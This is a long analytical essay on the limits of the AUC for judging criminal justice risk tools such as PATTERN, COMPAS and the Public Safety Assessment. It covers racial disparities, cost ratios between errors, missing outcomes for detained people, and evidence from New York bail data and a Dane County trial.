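| General scale | Medium risk starts at: 2021 | Medium risk starts at: 2022 | High risk starts at: 2021 | High risk starts at: 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Women | 35 | 39 | 52 | 53 |

A man with 35 points went from medium to low risk, which can lead to an earlier release. The AUC stayed the same because every man kept the same score. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that the department said it wanted to reduce racial disparities in the ratings, and they take this as proof that setting a cutoff is a policy choice.

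The choice implies a cost ratio, k, which one can calculate from the number of men in each band who reoffended. On the general scale, 5,053 men in the medium band had a new arrest or returned to custody and 3,529 did not. In the low band, 4,617 did and 10,067 did not. Flagging the medium band but not the low band makes sense if k is between 0.70 and 2.2. The same calculation for the violent scale gives k between 3.7 and 8.7. These ranges are at least consistent with each other, since a violent crime is worse than the average new arrest, and many people might accept both. The department could have defended its cutoffs by stating such ranges and giving reasons for them.

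The published AUCs also do not reflect errors staff made when scoring by hand, because the reviewers calculated each prisoner's score afterwards from records. When they compared computer-generated ratings with those staff had worked out by hand for people in custody in November 2020, more than 20% of prisoners had different risk levels. The prison service has since automated the scoring, which should remove many of these errors.

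Everyone in the 2024 review had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. The National Institute of Justice said the next review would be the first to include people whom staff had scored with the tool before release. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* still listed the August 2024 review as the newest, although the law calls for one every year.

### PATTERN and racial neutrality

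The Justice Department has also used the AUC to argue that PATTERN treats racial groups equally. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues quote a 2020 report that called it "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The 2024 review shows why this argument fails. The table gives the review's three-year results for the men's general scale. The third column compares each group with white men who had the same score.

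| Men | AUC | Reoffending at the same score | False positive rate | Share of reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | – | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Black | 0.75 | 6.6 points lower | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 4.3 points lower | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Native American | 0.73 | 12.5 points higher | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 9.3 points lower | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The scale has its highest AUC for Asian men, but relative to white men, it overestimates their risk more than any other group's. It ranks Asian men well among themselves but gives them too many points overall. An AUC for one group cannot reveal this error because it is calculated only from comparisons within that group.

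The false positive rate doesn't show whether the scale overestimates or underestimates a group's risk either. Black men and Native American men have the same rate, 0.41, but the scale overestimates risk for Black men and underestimates it for Native American men. Native American men have a high false positive rate because most of them have high scores, and 72% of them reoffended or returned to custody, compared with 50% of Black men.

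These differences affect who gets out early. Of the Native American men whom the scale rated low risk, 56% reoffended or returned to custody, compared with 55% of the Black men whom it rated medium risk. The two groups were almost equally risky, but only the first was on the favourable side of the cutoff. The prison service should flag both groups if it thinks k should be 1, and neither if it thinks k should be 0.7. No single cost ratio justifies flagging only the Black men, unless race itself is a reason.

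The general scale's overestimate for Black men grew while the AUC remained fairly steady. The reviewers found no significant overestimate for Black men released in 2014 and 2015, but found one of about 2 points for the 2016 releases, 3 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019. Over the same period, the AUC went from 0.784 to 0.790, 0.789 and 0.775, so someone who watched only the AUC would have seen little reason for concern.

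The error is reversed on the violent scale, where Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a violent arrest. The National Institute of Justice calls these differences its leading concern about PATTERN, and it no longer relies on equal AUCs to show that the tool is neutral. It is exploring whether predicting convictions would be better than predicting arrests. It also argues that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, a point that became well known through the dispute over COMPAS.

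### COMPAS in court

In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the use of his COMPAS scores at sentencing violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, partly because the company that makes the tool keeps its method secret. The court rejected his challenge but ruled that a score must not determine a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about the tool's limits. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the arguments about accuracy in the case relied on the AUC.

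An AUC is poor evidence on the question Loomis raised because it measures only ranking. A defendant who disputes a high-risk rating needs to know how many people with that rating were rearrested, and whether the people in the study resembled him. Even that information would not determine what a judge should do with the rating. If 75% of people with a high rating are rearrested, treating them as dangerous is justified at any k above 0.33, but not at Blackstone's ratio, where k is 0.1.

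### The defence against ProPublica

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In its data from Broward County, Florida, the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often missed white defendants who went on to have a new arrest. The tool's developers relied heavily on the AUC in their response, as did Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalysed ProPublica's data. (This Flores is not the one who worked on the bounded Brier score.) For any new arrest, they found an AUC of 0.71 overall, 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. For violent arrests, the figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.70.

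In addition to citing the AUC, they argue that a test is fair if the same score means the same thing for everyone, a standard they take from educational and psychological testing. COMPAS comes close to meeting this standard when the outcome being predicted is any new arrest.

| COMPAS rating | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
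| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that race did not significantly improve the prediction once they knew a defendant's score, age and sex. The risk also did not rise faster with the score for one race than for the other. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but they also had a higher rate of new arrests, 52% compared with 39%. Flores and colleagues therefore regard the difference in average scores as expected from a tool that works.

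Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also object to ProPublica's methods. The scales were meant for people on supervision after a conviction, but ProPublica tested them on defendants awaiting trial. The reporters combined the medium and high bands into one group, although the tool estimates probabilities and doesn't predict who will be arrested. They also treated a p-value of 0.0578, in a sample of more than 10,000 people, as evidence that the scores worked differently for the two races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp worry that a faulty accusation could push courts back to unaided judgement, which they say is less accurate and may be more biased. They don't endorse COMPAS or the use of such tools at sentencing.

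The objection about the p-value is fair. The objection about defendants awaiting trial is weaker, because Broward County was using these scales to assess them, as Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp acknowledge. The objection to combining two bands does little to defend the tool, since their own tables show a racial gap at either cutoff.

| Flagged bands | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | Share missed, white | Share missed, Black |
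|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The stricter cutoff wrongly flags far fewer people, but the false positive rate for Black defendants goes from about twice the white rate to nearly three times. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp note that some people would prefer the stricter cutoff and that those with a low tolerance for reoffending would prefer the looser one. This is a disagreement about k, and the AUC of 0.71 does not show which cutoff is better. For both races together, flagging only the high band is best if k is between 0.34 and 0.81, and flagging the medium band as well is best if k is between 0.81 and 2.1.

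### Why equal AUCs allow unequal false positive rates

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp say that COMPAS's similar AUCs for Black and white defendants, 0.70 and 0.69, contradict ProPublica's conclusions. The AUCs don't contradict them, because each one compares defendants only with others of the same race. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score would leave both AUCs unchanged, but it would put many more Black defendants above any given cutoff and make the tool plainly unfair. The evidence that COMPAS isn't unfair in this way comes from the rates of new arrests at each score.

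The same evidence explains ProPublica's finding. In a 2017 paper, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how a false positive rate depends on the base rate, π. The result is a rearrangement of the formula for the positive predictive value (PPV):

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With the medium and high bands flagged, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.642 × 0.681 × 0.504 = 0.22 for white defendants and 1.097 × 0.540 × 0.715 = 0.42 for Black defendants. If flags were equally reliable for both races and the tool flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, only the first factor would differ, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be 1.7 times as high. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't equalise the reliability of its flags, the share of reoffenders it flags and the false positive rate all at once.

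The whole gap in false positive rates in Broward County comes from the larger share of Black defendants in the higher bands, not from small differences in what the ratings mean for each race. Suppose that each rating meant the same for both races, so that 32% of people rated low, 55% of those rated medium and 75% of those rated high had a new arrest. With the actual numbers of people in each band, the false positive rates would still be 0.22 and 0.42. This supports the view of Goel and colleagues, whom the National Institute of Justice quotes, that such gaps often reveal more about the populations than about the tool.

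ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be flagged. The tool's defenders showed that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, but neither can be determined from an AUC.

### Comparing people across groups

Separate AUCs for each race leave out every pair that contains one Black and one white defendant. In 2019 Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed a cross-group AUC for these pairs, which is the chance that a person from one group who has the predicted outcome scores higher than a person from the other group who does not. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite their work to show that equal AUCs within groups don't establish that a tool is fair.

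The published counts for COMPAS's three bands are enough to work out all four versions, with ties counting half.

| Person with a new arrest | Compared with a white person without one | Compared with a Black person without one |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Black | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The figures within each race, 0.65 and 0.68, are lower than the defenders' because three bands carry less information than the full scores from 1 to 10. These two figures are similar, but the two cross-group figures are far apart. A Black defendant who is arrested again outranks a white defendant with no new arrest in 77% of pairs, while a white defendant who is arrested again outranks a Black defendant with no new arrest in only 55%, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

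The comparison also explains why the overall AUC the defenders report, 0.71, is higher than the AUC for either race. Mixed-race pairs make up almost half of all pairs, and the tool ranks them correctly slightly more often, on average, than same-race pairs, because race is related to both the scores and the arrests. A tool's overall AUC can therefore be higher than its AUC within every group.

However, a gap between the cross-group figures doesn't prove that the scores are biased. If each rating meant the same thing for both races, the figures would be 0.78 and 0.54, and the gap would be slightly wider than it is. Like the false positive rate, the cross-group AUC can be criticized for partly measuring the difference in base rates. It is most useful for correcting the claim that similar AUCs show equal treatment.

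A court could equalise false positive rates by using different cutoffs for Black and white defendants. Suppose it flagged everyone in the high band and every white defendant in the medium band, but only a random 28% of Black defendants in the medium band. Both false positive rates would be 0.22. Compared with flagging the whole medium band, the court would flag about 308 fewer Black defendants who had no new arrest, but miss about 396 more who did. If a miss counts k times as much as a wrongful flag, the change reduces the total loss from errors only when k is below about 0.78. At k = 2, it would raise the total loss by 18%. Someone might still favour the change at a higher k, for example because a wrongful flag does more harm to people whom the police already stop more often.

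All of these calculations use arrests to measure offending. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp themselves say that the difference in base rates reflects the criminal justice system as well as the behaviour of defendants. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, Black and white defendants rated medium could have the same risk of arrest even though the Black defendants were less likely to offend. The court would then be applying a lower threshold of offending risk to Black defendants than it intended, and neither the AUCs nor the rates of new arrests would show it.

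## Evaluating the decisions made with a risk tool

A court could pick the tool and cutoff with the lowest expected loss, at a cost ratio everyone accepted, and still not know whether its decisions had improved. Expected loss assumes that judges flag exactly the people above the cutoff and that researchers know what all of them would have done if released. In practice, nobody knows what detained people would have done, supervision changes what released people do, and judges often disagree with the tool.

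### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a judge detains a defendant, the outcome that a risk tool is designed to predict cannot be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, because judges try to detain the riskiest defendants.

This problem has not arisen in the invented example so far because all 1,000 people were at liberty. Suppose instead that a judge detains 100 of the 140 people in tool A's high band, and that police would have rearrested 50 of those 100 had they been released. The records then include outcomes for everyone in the medium and low bands but for only 40 people in the high band, ten of whom were rearrested. An analyst evaluating the tool has to decide how to account for the missing outcomes of the 100 detained people.

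| What the analyst assumes about the 100 detained people | AUC | Correct flags, high band | False positives, high band | Flagging the band is worthwhile if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 50 would have had a new arrest | 0.698 | 60 | 80 | 1.33 |
| Nothing (leaves them out) | 0.652 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| All would have had a new arrest | 0.783 | 110 | 30 | 0.27 |
| Same rate as released people in the band | 0.644 | 35 | 105 | 3 |

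A court with a k of 2 should flag the high band, but an analyst would advise against it if they left out the detained people or assigned them the rate of the released people in their band. The second method fails because this judge noticed something that the tool doesn't record and used it to detain the riskier people. Leaving out the detained people also hides the most serious false positives. Of the 80 harmless people in the high band, 50 are in jail and can't be identified from the records.

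The missing outcomes can change which tool has the higher AUC. Suppose that, among people with the same outcome, tool B's bands are unrelated to tool A's bands and to the judge's choices. Leaving out the detained people then lowers A's AUC to 0.652 but keeps B's at about 0.678, so B seems to rank people better when A does. A tool that judges already use can therefore look worse than an untried one. Missing outcomes can also make an AUC too high. If the judge had chosen badly and only 30 of the 100 would have had a new arrest, A's AUC among released people would be 0.707.

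The same gap affects how developers build tools. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates risk only for the kind of person whose outcome could be observed because of an earlier human decision. Statisticians can fill in the missing outcomes in several ways, but all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

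### Supervision that works

Supervision causes a different problem, because the outcomes are recorded but the court has changed them. Suppose the court supervises the 470 people in A's high and medium bands, and supervision prevents a third of the 150 new arrests they would otherwise have had. An analyst working from the records will count the 50 people whose arrests were prevented as false positives, and A's AUC will fall from 0.698 to 0.635. If supervision prevented all 150 arrests, the AUC would be 0.25, far worse than chance, even though the court had used the tool to find three quarters of the people who needed supervision.

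Using the outcomes that people would have had without supervision solves this problem but can make the programme look more effective than it is. Suppose a new arrest is four times as bad as supervising a harmless person. The expected loss is 520 if the court flags the two bands and 800 if it flags nobody, but the first figure assumes that every correct flag prevents an arrest. If supervision prevents only 50 arrests, 150 still happen, and the total harm is 4 × 150 + 320 = 920, which is worse than supervising nobody.

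Imai and colleagues (2023) sort people into those whose misconduct the stricter decision would prevent, those who would offend whatever the judge decided, and those who would not offend in either case. Of the 470 flagged people, 50 are in the first group, 100 in the second and 320 in the third. Researchers can't observe which group a person belongs to, since each person gets only one decision.

### Bail decisions in New York City

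Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to compare an algorithm with judges despite the missing outcomes. They used over 500,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of their working paper. They trained a machine-learning model to predict, from information that judges also had, which defendants would miss a court date.

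*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges in New York decide on release by predicting whether defendants would fail to appear. This made New York a good place for the comparison, because where judges have other aims, such as punishment, a decision that looks like a bad prediction may reflect those aims instead.

The courts also assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, which helped researchers deal with the missing outcomes. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80, researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court dates. They can simulate detaining the ten with the highest predicted risk, then compare the missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the stricter judge's 80. This requires no guesses because the lenient judge released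 everyone in the simulation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how far judges had relied on facts missing from the data.

In the simulations, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Both options are better than the judges' decisions at any cost ratio, since each reduces one harm and leaves the other unchanged. But a court needs a cost ratio to choose between them. If judges detained 250 of 1,000 defendants and 100 of the 750 they released missed court, the first option would result in 250 detentions and about 75 missed dates, and the second in about 145 detentions and 100 missed dates. The first is better only if one missed court date is worse than about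 4.2 detentions, and few people would accept that ratio.

The judges released about half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and those released missed court at 3.6 times the overall rate. Stricter judges detained more people at all levels of risk, not just more high-risk people. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. A version of the model that kept the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail no higher than their share of all defendants still reduced missed court dates by 23.0%.

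These gains are simulated, and they don't carry over to the tools in use. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their own model, which is more complex than a points system like the Public Safety Assessment. If the model changes who is detained but not how many, it must release some people whom judges had jailed, so the reported gains rely partly on assumed outcomes for those people. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance digest, even a perfect model would achieve nothing if judges ignored it.

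Rambachan (2024) used the same New York data but assumed less about what judges want. If a judge releases people with a 40% risk but detains people with a 20% risk, no single cost ratio explains the decisions, so the judge either misjudges risk or considers something other than risk. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a share of judges, but Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misreports it as algorithms being 20% more accurate. In Rambachan's analysis, replacing judges' decisions with a model's where such mistakes occur improved results. Whether it was better to replace all their decisions depended on the assumed goals of the system.

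### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk tool in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge received the person's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation calculated from them by a fixed formula. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

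They count cash bail as the flag. A false positive is a person who gets cash bail but would not have had a new arrest on a signature bond, and a miss is a person who gets a signature bond and has a new arrest. Researchers can't count the false positives in either half of the trial, but they can tell how much the tool changed the number. Because the assignment was random, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both halves. Each of those people is either a correct release, which the records show, or a false positive, which they don't. If correct releases fall by 20 per 1,000, false positives must have risen by 20. (One equation in the published paper has the sign reversed, but the main theorem is right.)

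Suppose that showing judges the scores changes the results as follows, per 1,000 people.

| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 580 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 250 | 280 |

The scores prevent ten misses and add 20 false positives, so they help if k is above 2. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that a court needs only two figures for this calculation, the change in releases and the change in misses. With the loss measured in false positives,

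change in loss = (1 + k) × change in misses − change in releases

Here it is (1 + k) × (−10) + 30, or 20 − 10k.

In the actual trial, the scores made no significant difference to either kind of error, but they may still have had an effect. If a fifth of the people in each half got a signature bond and had a new arrest, the margin of error on the difference would be about 36 people per 1,000. The trial could easily have failed to detect a reduction of 20 misses per 1,000, which at k = 4 counts as much as 80 false positives.

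### The tool on its own

No court in the trial let the PSA decide cases, but researchers know what it would have recommended in every case.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without PSA: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Without PSA: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| With PSA: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| With PSA: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

When the tool was stricter than the judge, as in the 195 cases, the person got a signature bond, so the outcome is on record. When the judge was stricter, as in the 89 cases, nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had followed the tool. D'Amour had the same problem with small loans, because an applicant the lender turned down never had a chance to repay.

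A calculation with the trial's counts shows how much depends on the 89 cases. If 65 of the 195 people had a new arrest, following the PSA instead of the judge would have had these results.

| If a signature bond had led to a new arrest for | Change in misses | Change in false positives | PSA alone is better if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 89 | −65 | +41 | above 0.63 |
| A third of the 89 | −35 | +71 | above 2 |
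| All of the 89 | +24 | +130 | never |

If k is below 0.63, the judge's decisions are better whatever the 89 would have done, but above that the data can't show whose decisions are better. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a refined version of this reasoning that combines both halves of the trial to narrow the range and allows for chance. They vary the cost of a false positive from a hundredth of the cost of a miss to 100 times that cost, so k falls from 100 to 0.01.

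For new arrests, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the corresponding figures for two other outcomes in an October 2024 preprint.

| Outcome | Share of cases with the outcome | Judge alone is better if a false positive costs at least | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 25% | 1.78 misses | 0.56 or less |
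| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 misses | 0.61 or less |
| New violent arrest | 5% | 0.35 misses | 2.9 or less |

At the other cost ratios, neither is clearly better. The PSA alone is never clearly better, even when a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false positive. The results for judges who saw the scores are similar. For white people and for women, the comparison on new arrests is inconclusive at every cost ratio. For violent arrests, the judge's advantage covers a wider range of cost ratios, presumably because these arrests are so rare that nearly all the extra cash bail would go to people who would not have been arrested for violence.

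Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge. This is well supported for false positives, since the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and judges imposed it in about 25%. For new arrests overall, however, the data don't show whether the PSA or the judge makes fewer errors in total. Someone who thinks a miss is worse than a false positive also can't conclude from these data that the judge is better.

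The comparison also tests the county's formula as much as the scores, because the formula sets the cutoff for cash bail. A higher cutoff for the same scores would have produced fewer false positives. The PSA's guidelines now rule out recommending cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judges. They told it to choose cash bail if the risks were "too high" but gave it no cost ratio, so its harshness may reflect a high k as well as poor predictions.

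Cash bail also differs from detention. Some people pay and go home, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked to hold them. A false positive in this trial may therefore have meant having to pay a deposit or spending weeks in jail, and these two outcomes should have very different values of k.

### When judges overrule the tool

Judges in Dane County who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it in 76% of cases, while those who did not see it made the choice it recommended in 70%. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the recommendation, which changed only about one decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70% figure as the rate for judges who saw the PSA.

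Judges often have information that the tool doesn't use, so frequent overrides aren't necessarily a fault. Whether an override was right depends on the person's risk and on k. If a judge releases someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the records show whether that person had a new arrest. When a judge overrules the tool to detain someone, there is usually no outcome to check, so the mistakes a court finds when it reviews its overrides will mostly be lenient ones.

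Angelova and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the random assignment of cases to 62 judges. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely than others to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although that is a weak predictor of misconduct. Additional information about a defendant can thus improve or worsen decisions, depending on which facts a judge considers important.

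In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from the sentencing tool's advice in ways related to age, employment, marital status and race. Departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The tool's influence on judges weakened over time. If judges had always followed the advice to divert low-risk people, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher. Whether that is a good exchange depends on k. The estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. In the invented example, making the same assumption raised the count of false positives from 80 to 105.

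Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the cases in which judges should see or follow the PSA. When both errors counted equally, the best rule was to show it only for people who had a violence flag and fairly high scores for missed court dates and new arrests. Even that rule would reduce the share of wrong decisions by only one percentage point. The best rule might be different at a higher k.

### Costs and a comparison policy

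To evaluate decisions made with a risk tool, a researcher has to state the costs of the two kinds of error, compare the tool with another policy, and consider the people in jail. A researcher can calculate an AUC from the records of released people without doing any of this.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes putting one cost on each crime or missed court date and another on each detention, instead of on false positives and misses. In a randomised trial, researchers could then add up the crimes and detentions in each group without guessing who would have offended if released. This method credits detention or supervision only with the crimes it prevents, which the Dane County analysis cannot do. Ben-Michael and colleagues object that separate totals for decisions and outcomes don't show how good the individual decisions were. A defendant who wants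 to know whether courts impose bail needlessly has reason to agree, though an official who wants to know whether total harm fell may prefer the totals.

A tool can look useful when compared with one policy but not with another. In the invented example, the judge who detained 100 people from tool A's high band could have detained nobody or the whole band instead.

| Policy | False positives | Misses | Loss at k = 2 | Loss at k = 4 |
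|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain nobody | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Follow the judge | 50 | 150 | 350 | 650 |
| Detain A's high band | 80 | 140 | 360 | 640 |

At a cost ratio of k = 2, following the tool is better than releasing everyone but worse than leaving the decision to the judge. At k = 4, it is better than both. Researchers who compared the tool only with releasing everyone would recommend it at both cost ratios.

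The comparisons also differ in how much a researcher has to assume. The judge and the tool disagree only about the 40 high-band people whom the judge released, and their outcomes are on record. Detaining them would prevent 10 misses and add 30 false positives, so the tool is better than the judge if k is above 3, whatever the 100 people in jail would have done. Whether detaining those 100 is better than releasing them depends on what they would have done if released, which nobody observed. At k = 2, detaining them is better if more than a third would have had a new arrest. The true figure is half, but a researcher who estimated it from the released people in the same band would get a quarter and wrongly conclude that releasing them was better.

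## Why the AUC remains the standard

The AUC became the standard measure for risk tools partly because a researcher can calculate it without stating a cost, choosing a cutoff or guessing what detained people would have done if released. Its history in other fields also played a part, as did verbal labels that make a modest AUC sound impressive. There is good documentary evidence for all three explanations. A fourth, that agencies like the AUC because it spares them a political choice, is plausible but mostly inferred from how agencies behave.

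### From radar to violence prediction

Flores and colleagues, who devised the bounded Brier score, trace the ROC plot from radar engineering in the early 1950s to psychology, where researchers used it to study perception. Radiologists then adopted it because looking for a blurry tumour on an X-ray is a similar problem. Psychologists were using the area under the curve by the 1960s, and medical researchers adopted it in the following decades.

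Violence researchers at first counted right and wrong predictions at a single cutoff. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, describes how this changed. Monahan's influential 1981 review relied on measures such as the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. In 1993 Hart, Webster and Menzies questioned this approach because the field had begun to treat risk as a matter of degree, rather than classing people as dangerous or not. Mossman introduced ROC analysis to the field in 1994, and a year later Rice and Harris recommended it as the new standard.

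The main alternative, the share of correct predictions, has two well-known faults. It counts both kinds of error equally, and it gives a high score to a tool that predicts a rare event will never happen. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite Swets, who criticised the measure in 1988. By this measure, the invented tool A looks worthless, although it ranks people much better than chance.

According to Mossman (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Assessments Using Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, ROC analysis also played a central role in moving psychiatrists and psychologists from believing that they could not predict violence to feeling certain that they could do so much better than chance. Mossman helped bring about this change, so he may overstate its importance. But a profession would understandably keep a measure that showed its predictions had some value.

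Maloof (1999), in *A machine learning researcher's foray into recidivism prediction*, also used ROC analysis because he wanted to choose among techniques when the two errors had "unequal but unknown" costs and one outcome was much more common than the other. His results contradicted those he had obtained with a traditional method of evaluation.

An ROC curve is useful when the costs of errors are unknown, because an agency can decide on its cost ratio later and then find the best point on the curve. It can't do this with the area alone. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that scientists in the 1980s treated the area as a statistic of the curve and compared areas with significance tests. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a series of papers promoted the AUC as a replacement for the share of correct predictions. Much of the earlier statistical care disappeared, and a 2004 paper called the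 AUC "provably superior" to the error rate.

Machine learning researchers also liked the AUC because it measures only how well a model ranks cases. Flores and colleagues note that popular methods of the time, such as naive Bayes, produced very inaccurate probabilities. The AUC let developers show that a model ranked cases well even if its probabilities were useless. Developers now have standard ways to correct probabilities, so this reason is much weaker.

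### The convenience of a measure without a cutoff

Over half of the studies that validate violence risk tools report only the AUC, according to Singh. He cites *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies* (Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn, 2013), which reviewed 47 studies published between 1990 and 2011. Researchers justify the AUC by pointing out that it needs no cutoff and is little affected by changes in the base rate. The other reason they give most often is that it has become the de facto standard.

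The AUC can remain the standard even after the reasons for adopting it no longer hold, because developers of a new tool want to show that it is better than existing ones, and the figure available for those is usually an AUC. PATTERN's developers, for example, compared its AUC with those of existing tools.

The AUC is insensitive to the base rate, which is an advantage when comparing studies. An older measure, the correlation between the score and the outcome, has a low ceiling when the event is rare. Singh reports that it cannot exceed 0.47 if 5% of people are violent, or 0.27 if 1% are. A reader who assumes that the scale goes up to 1 will underrate the tool. If the scores of violent and non-violent people follow two bell curves of the same width and the AUC is 0.70, the correlation is 0.35 when half of the people are violent and 0.16 when 5% are. The tool ranks people equally well in both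 groups. Smithson's *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve* lists this insensitivity among the AUC's advantages, along with its robustness to outliers.

For someone making a decision, the AUC's independence from the base rate is a drawback, because flags become less reliable as the event becomes rarer. Suppose a tool with an AUC of 0.71 and bell-shaped scores flags 10% of non-violent people. Its flags are right 76% of the time if half of the people scored are violent, but only 14% of the time if 5% are violent.

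Singh thinks the problem arises because researchers designed ROC analysis for diagnosis. A radiologist's patient either already has a tumour or does not, and the question is whether the radiologist can find it. A court instead needs to know how often its predictions will come true.

Another argument for the AUC is that many tools have more than two levels of risk, while measures such as the positive predictive value require a single cutoff. The National Institute of Corrections' *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of Risk/Need Assessments*, a set of slides for correctional agencies, criticises "overreliance on binary decision making" and describes binary models as irrelevant in criminal justice. But an agency with three bands can report the errors at both cutoffs. Many of the decisions based on these tools are also binary, such as whether a federal prisoner qualifies for extra release credits.

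Software may explain a small part of why the AUC remains the standard. Singh notes that in 2013 the common statistics packages calculated the AUC but not the "number needed to detain", which is how many flagged people a court must detain to prevent one violent act. Flores and colleagues blame a lack of software for the neglect of measures that cover a realistic range of costs, and they have released a free package called briertools. Lack of software can't be the main explanation, though, because the number needed to detain is easy to calculate without it, as 1 divided by the positive predictive value.

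### How 0.7 became a good score

Few judges or legislators know what an AUC of 0.70 means, but they understand a label such as "good". According to Singh, violence researchers rely on such benchmarks more for the AUC than for any other measure.

One widely used set of labels comes from Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, a review for the Council of State Governments Justice Center. They based it on Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In 2005 Rice and Harris published a table for converting d into an AUC. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

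AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Desmarais and Singh used the conversions to set the lower limits of their categories.

| Cohen's d | Cohen's label | Equivalent AUC | Label from Desmarais and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | 0.56 | Fair |
| 0.5 | Medium | 0.64 | Good |
| 0.8 | Large | 0.71 | Excellent |

Tools were thus called "excellent" because a difference between two averages was "large". No step in this conversion involved the costs of errors or a count of the errors at a cutoff. The tool whose flags were wrong 86% of the time when 5% of people were violent has an AUC of 0.71, so it would count as excellent.

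Rice and Harris did not intend their table for this purpose, and in the same article they urged researchers and practitioners to describe effect sizes with numbers instead of verbal labels. People have still cited them for a pass mark. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe a 2020 report by the research organisation Mathematica on predicting problems such as absence and low grades among school pupils. The report treated an AUC of 0.70 or more as "a strong model fit" and cited Rice and Harris. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a d of 0.74, which isn't one of Cohen's boundaries either.

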